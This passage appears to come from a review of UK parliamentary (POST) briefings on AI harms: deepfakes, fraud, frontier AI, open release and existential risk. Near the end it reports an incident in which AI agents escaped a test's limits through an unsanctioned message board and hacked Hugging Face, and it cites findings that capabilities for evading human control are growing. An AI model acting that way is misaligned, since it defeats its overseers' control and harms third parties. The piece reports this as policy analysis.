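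POST had treated the effect on elections as an open question, so later evidence does not contradict it. But its early briefings gave members little help in judging how likely a serious effect was.

### Harms that election results miss

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Don't Panic Yet* argues that the focus on elections can distract from other harms of generative AI. Sexual deepfakes are the clearest example. During the 2024 campaign, people made pornographic deepfakes of female UK politicians, many of whom said they felt distressed and "sick". Stockwell warned that further cases could discourage women from standing for office. Other deepfakes drew violent comments against the MPs they depicted. The Munich Security Conference cites an estimate that non-consensual sexual images and videos of women make up 90% of all deepfakes. The explainer's section on deepfakes lists privacy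 and crime among the implications but does not mention sexual images.

Fraud may matter more to the public than election interference. When Full Fact and the polling company Ipsos asked focus groups in 2024 what misinformation meant to them, fraud and scams were by far the most common examples, according to Baird and colleagues. AI-generated audio makes some frauds easier because it can imitate a person the victim trusts.

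POST raised the loss of trust from the start. POSTnote 719 added that frequent exposure to false information can make credible information harder to identify, and may lead people to distrust everything, including sources they used to rely on (Transparency International UK). Stockwell saw signs of this in 2024, when some people remained unsure what to believe even after fact-checkers exposed a deepfake. The evidence consists mainly of online comments and individual cases, which cannot show how far trust has fallen or how much of any fall is due to AI.

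Warnings about AI can add to distrust. In 2024 internet users accused a real parliamentary candidate of being AI-generated because his profile picture looked edited, and he received online abuse.

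## How POST handled frontier AI and disagreement about existential risk

POST's December 2023 explainer gives deepfakes and disinformation most of a page, but existential risk (a risk that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) only two brief mentions and a footnote. The explainer reports that experts disagree about whether AI could equal or surpass human intelligence. It omits their disagreement about whether advanced AI would threaten human survival, which a paper that POST cited covers in a few sentences.

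### Frontier AI and open release

Gajjar quotes the definition of frontier AI that the UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* adopted for the Bletchley summit. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In 2023 this mainly meant a few large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The definition doesn't mention danger, and a model stops being frontier AI once better ones appear.

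In April 2023 the Government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, to give the UK "sovereign capabilities" and promote the wide use of safe and reliable models. After the summit the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, whose job was to test new types of AI for safety. Gajjar records this change of purpose but does not explain what the Government feared frontier models might do.

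The explainer comes closest to doing so in its account of open-source AI. Some companies keep their models private. Others host them online, where outside developers can fine-tune but not fundamentally change them, and some let anyone download, modify and distribute them under a licence. Open release helps more developers spot biases, risks and faults. But some experts said that releasing frontier models this way could help malicious actors, for example to mount cyber-attacks on national infrastructure. Gajjar could have added that a developer cannot recall a model once other people have copies.

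Gajjar describes open source as making code freely available. For a large language model, the parameters matter at least as much, because nobody can run the trained model without them.

The same section covers the concentration of power. Only a few large companies had built frontier models, because of the computing power and data required. *Future risks of frontier AI*, a 2023 Government Office for Science paper that Gajjar cites, predicted that this would continue. It named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and suggested that companies such as Amazon and Apple might join them within 18 months. Small companies, academics and open-source developers might be unable to compete. This concern conflicts with the one about misuse, because keeping the strongest models closed also leaves a few firms in control of them. Gajjar sets out both concerns but does not point out the trade-off.

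### Two mentions of existential risk

The explainer lists "potential existential risks" third among nine harms and challenges, between the spread of false information and data security. A footnote gives a definition from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The explainer cites nine references together for the whole list, so a reader cannot tell which of them supports this item.

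The second mention comes under lack of transparency. Some models are so complex that nobody may be able to tell how they produced an output. Gajjar writes that this raises concerns about fairness, safety, reliability, liability and "potential existential risks", particularly in high-risk settings such as healthcare. The example that follows is a person who is harmed by an AI system's decision and cannot find out what went wrong or who is liable, which is a serious problem but not an existential risk. Lack of transparency could contribute to existential risk if developers who cannot see how a model makes decisions fail to notice that it is pursuing a goal they did not intend, but the explainer does not make this connection.

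Existential risk is missing from the list of concerns in the explainer's overview, and none of the nine parts of its chapter on concerns is about it. Section 7.2 discusses future AI in about 90 words, at the end of a chapter on perceptions of AI that deals mostly with public opinion.

To weigh a claim about extreme risk, a member would want to know what the claim is, who makes it, how the harm would happen, how likely it is and how critics respond. The explainer answers these questions better when it discusses whether very capable AI is possible than when it discusses the dangers of such AI.

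| Question | AI could equal or surpass human intelligence | AI could be an existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | Experts differ on "if, how and when" this is achievable | "Potential existential risks", with a definition |
| Who makes it? | Microsoft makes a related claim; the critics have no names | Nobody named |
| How would it happen? | No explanation | No explanation |
| How likely is it? | No estimate | No estimate |
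| What do critics reply? | Current AI is fundamentally different from human intelligence | No reply |

### Whether such AI is possible

Section 7.2 defines two terms for future AI. Artificial general intelligence is a theoretical form of AI that performs at human level or better across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would exceed human performance in most domains. POST cites a 2016 survey of expert opinion on the future of AI for the second definition, but the explainer reports none of the survey's results.

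Gajjar pairs a Microsoft paper with its critics. Microsoft claimed in 2023 that some new language models had "more general intelligence than previous models". The paper's title, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, is bolder than the words Gajjar quotes, since a model can be more general than its predecessors and still fall far short of human ability. The explainer's text does not name the model Microsoft tested, GPT-4. The explainer also does not mention that Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, which made GPT-4.

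Gajjar writes that others dispute Microsoft's claim, citing only a *New York Times* article. Gajjar also writes that some experts say current AI and human intelligence are fundamentally different and cannot be compared, for instance because AI cannot learn abstract concepts. The sources for this are the same article, a Goldman Sachs report and a paper on the academic networking site ResearchGate. This is weak support for a summary of expert opinion, and a reader cannot tell whether most experts were sceptical or only a few.

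By 2026 there was strong evidence that AI could handle abstract concepts. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March, humans could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In October OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem in theoretical computer science. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse*.

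Even if AI reaches such results in a different way from people, as a sceptic could still argue, that difference no longer implies much about what AI can do. Gajjar was careful to write "current AI", which fairly described the sceptics' target in 2023, but the explainer still contains the 2023 version of the argument.

### Whether such AI would be dangerous

None of these results settles whether advanced AI would be dangerous. Someone may expect general intelligence within a few years and trust developers to control it, or think it impossible and still worry that criminals or hostile states will use less capable systems to cause a catastrophe. *Future risks of frontier AI* likewise notes that frontier models could be powerful or risky without being generally intelligent.

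Section 7.2 of POST's explainer ends by stating that the risks and opportunities of future AI depend on its capabilities, how people use it, "geopolitics, access, ownership, safety measures and public attitudes". The explainer cites *Future risks of frontier AI* for the last five factors, which appear in that paper in the same order. Two sentences after listing them, *Future risks of frontier AI* states that there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it is misaligned (pursuing goals that its developers did not intend), misused or inadequately controlled. It adds that many experts consider this highly unlikely. Among other conditions, AI systems would have to outpace people's efforts to limit the danger and gain control over critical systems.

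The UK Government published the paper to build a shared understanding and invited readers to challenge its conclusions. In a few lines, the paper states the claim, gives a rough likelihood, outlines a mechanism and reports the main reason for doubt. It doesn't name the experts or put a number on "highly unlikely", so it does not fully answer the five questions either, but it would have given members a much better starting point than the explainer did.

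### The policy note and the people POST consulted

Both times the explainer mentions existential risk, it refers readers to the forthcoming note on policy, POSTnote 708. POST's web summary of that note has five key points, covering matters such as privacy, labour rights, existing law and regulators' resources. It lists "safety" among the principles that the Government wanted regulators to consider. The summary doesn't mention existential risk, frontier AI or general intelligence, so it answers none of the five questions. However, a summary this short must leave out most of a briefing, so these omissions aren't evidence that the full note left out the subject.

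POST's acknowledgements partly show whom it consulted. Besides members of the POST Board, the explainer names 11 people and the policy note names 19.

| Affiliation | POSTbrief 57 | POSTnote 708 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, including joint posts at the Alan Turing Institute | 7 | 6 |
| Alan Turing Institute only | 0 | 1 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI | 2 | 3 |
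| Google and Google DeepMind | 0 | 2 |
| Mozilla Foundation, Liberty, Public Law Project and Trades Union Congress | 0 | 5 |
| Other public and professional bodies | 2 | 2 |

Nine of the 11 people on the explainer's list reviewed the draft, including an official from the Government Office for Science, which produced *Future risks of frontier AI*. The lists do not give academics' fields, but the organisations on the note's list reflect its focus on civil liberties, public law and work. A national centre for AI in tertiary education also contributed to the note.

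Neither list includes an organisation that works mainly on extreme risks. Both omit the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, although POST used its definition, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose research the explainer cites on open-source models. POST may have approached them without success, and both lists may be incomplete, since they introduce the names with "including". A contributor's affiliation also does not show what they think about existential risk or what they told POST about it. The lists do show that few contributors had a professional stake in the subject, which made gaps in POST's coverage of it easier to miss.

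### What members could read elsewhere

Parliament also had other sources on the subject. In July 2023 the House of Lords Library (2023) published a briefing for a debate on advanced AI, its risks and possible regulation. It described general intelligence as not yet achieved. In August the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) set out twelve challenges for policy. The last, "the existential challenge", took up at most two pages. POST cited both documents in the references for its list of harms, but did not indicate there that the committee's report had a section on existential risk.

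The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024, seven weeks after POST's explainer. The inquiry looked at how language models might develop over the next three years, a period short enough to examine with some confidence. Two sentences on the report's first page contrast people who considered AI over-hyped with others who feared that machines would eventually outstrip human comprehension and control. POST's explainer does not describe this fear.

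The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD) illustrates existential risk with a story in which someone asks a powerful AI system to reverse ocean acidification. The system invents a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and people suffocate. The harm occurs without malice, because the system is very powerful and its instruction leaves out something essential. WFD then asks whether such risks are realistic and quotes named sceptics, including the AI researcher François Chollet. The story is far-fetched and doesn't show that such an outcome is likely, but it makes the argument easy to understand and criticise.

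By 2026 there was more evidence, and a House of Lords Library briefing quotes a finding by the Government's AI Security Institute that some capabilities AI would need to evade human control are improving. Nobody knows how fast they will advance or whether AI systems would use them. The briefing reports, without taking a side, that experts disagree about when, if ever, loss of control will become a significant risk, and that some argue the risk could be existential if an AI system controlled weapons or financial systems.

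### Whether POST was too brief

POST's explainer appeared a month after an international summit on the safety of frontier AI, so Members could reasonably expect it to explain what the summit had been about. They might also have wanted help deciding which risks to prioritise. *Government policy on AI* (2024) describes an ongoing dispute between people who think new forms of familiar problems, such as bias and inequality, deserve the most attention and people who think the threat of extinction does. It argues that it should be possible to look critically at both. POST included both in one list and did not mention the dispute.

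In POST's defence, the explainer was mainly a technical document, and POST had planned a separate note on policy. POST must use the most robust evidence available, and in 2023 the case for existential risk rested largely on argument, since no one had observed anything close to such a catastrophe. Giving the risk more space might have lent credibility to an outcome that many experts considered highly unlikely. POST also tries not to duplicate other parliamentary work, and a Commons committee had just covered the subject.

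POST also supports Parliament in ways other than briefings. Bennett lists access to experts and confidential enquiries among its services. A POST fellow was on the staff of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee when it finished its inquiry in May 2024, according to the committee's *Governance of AI* (2024).

Duplication is the strongest of these defences, though it would be stronger if the explainer had directed readers to the committee's discussion. POST's rule against drawing conclusions is a weaker defence, because reporting that experts disagree is not a conclusion, and Gajjar did report disagreement about open-source models and general intelligence. POST can also write about severe and uncertain dangers, as it did in a May 2026 rapid response on climate tipping points, which it introduced as potentially abrupt, long-lived and irreversible shifts. Existential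 risk from AI is more speculative, but the explainer could have described the disagreement in two or three sentences, using a source already in its reference list.

### Later coverage

POST's next general article on AI, a rapid response published in May 2024, moved further from the subject. It mentions the Bletchley summit but not existential risk, frontier AI or general intelligence, and deals with effects that people could already observe, such as biased hiring systems and police facial recognition. Section 7.2 of the explainer had listed factors that would determine the "risks and opportunities" of future AI. The article ends by acknowledging possible harms, such as greater inequality, and then gives a similar list, without geopolitics, of what will determine how society "benefits" from AI.

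In October 2024, POST's *Horizon scanning* series included an article on AI ethics, governance and regulation, which POST introduced by saying that AI poses significant challenges for regulators in many areas. The next day, POST published another scan on how digital technologies and AI could help the world respond to climate change, inequality and "other threats" (POST). Its introduction presents AI as a way to deal with global threats, not as a possible threat itself. A third scan, on the workforce, builds on the two early briefings, citing the explainer for its points on the demand for AI skills and POSTnote 708 for its points on retraining.

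By then, ministers had become more explicit about the possibility of very advanced AI. In a written answer on 17 December 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra acknowledged considerable debate and uncertainty about general intelligence and superintelligence, but said that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament). POST had not yet published its planned briefing on the future of AI.

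Parliament's questions had meanwhile become more concrete. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah raised a July incident with the Minister for AI. Several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. She asked what the incident meant for the UK's safety framework, whether the rules for reporting such incidents were adequate, and whether developers tested their systems robustly enough before release. She also asked whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the Government was considering legal requirements.

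The letter does not mention existential risk, and a break-in at one company is far from the control over critical systems that the Government Office for Science described. But the agents got around limits people had set for them. A member who read only POST's explainer in 2023 would have had little reason to expect that problem.
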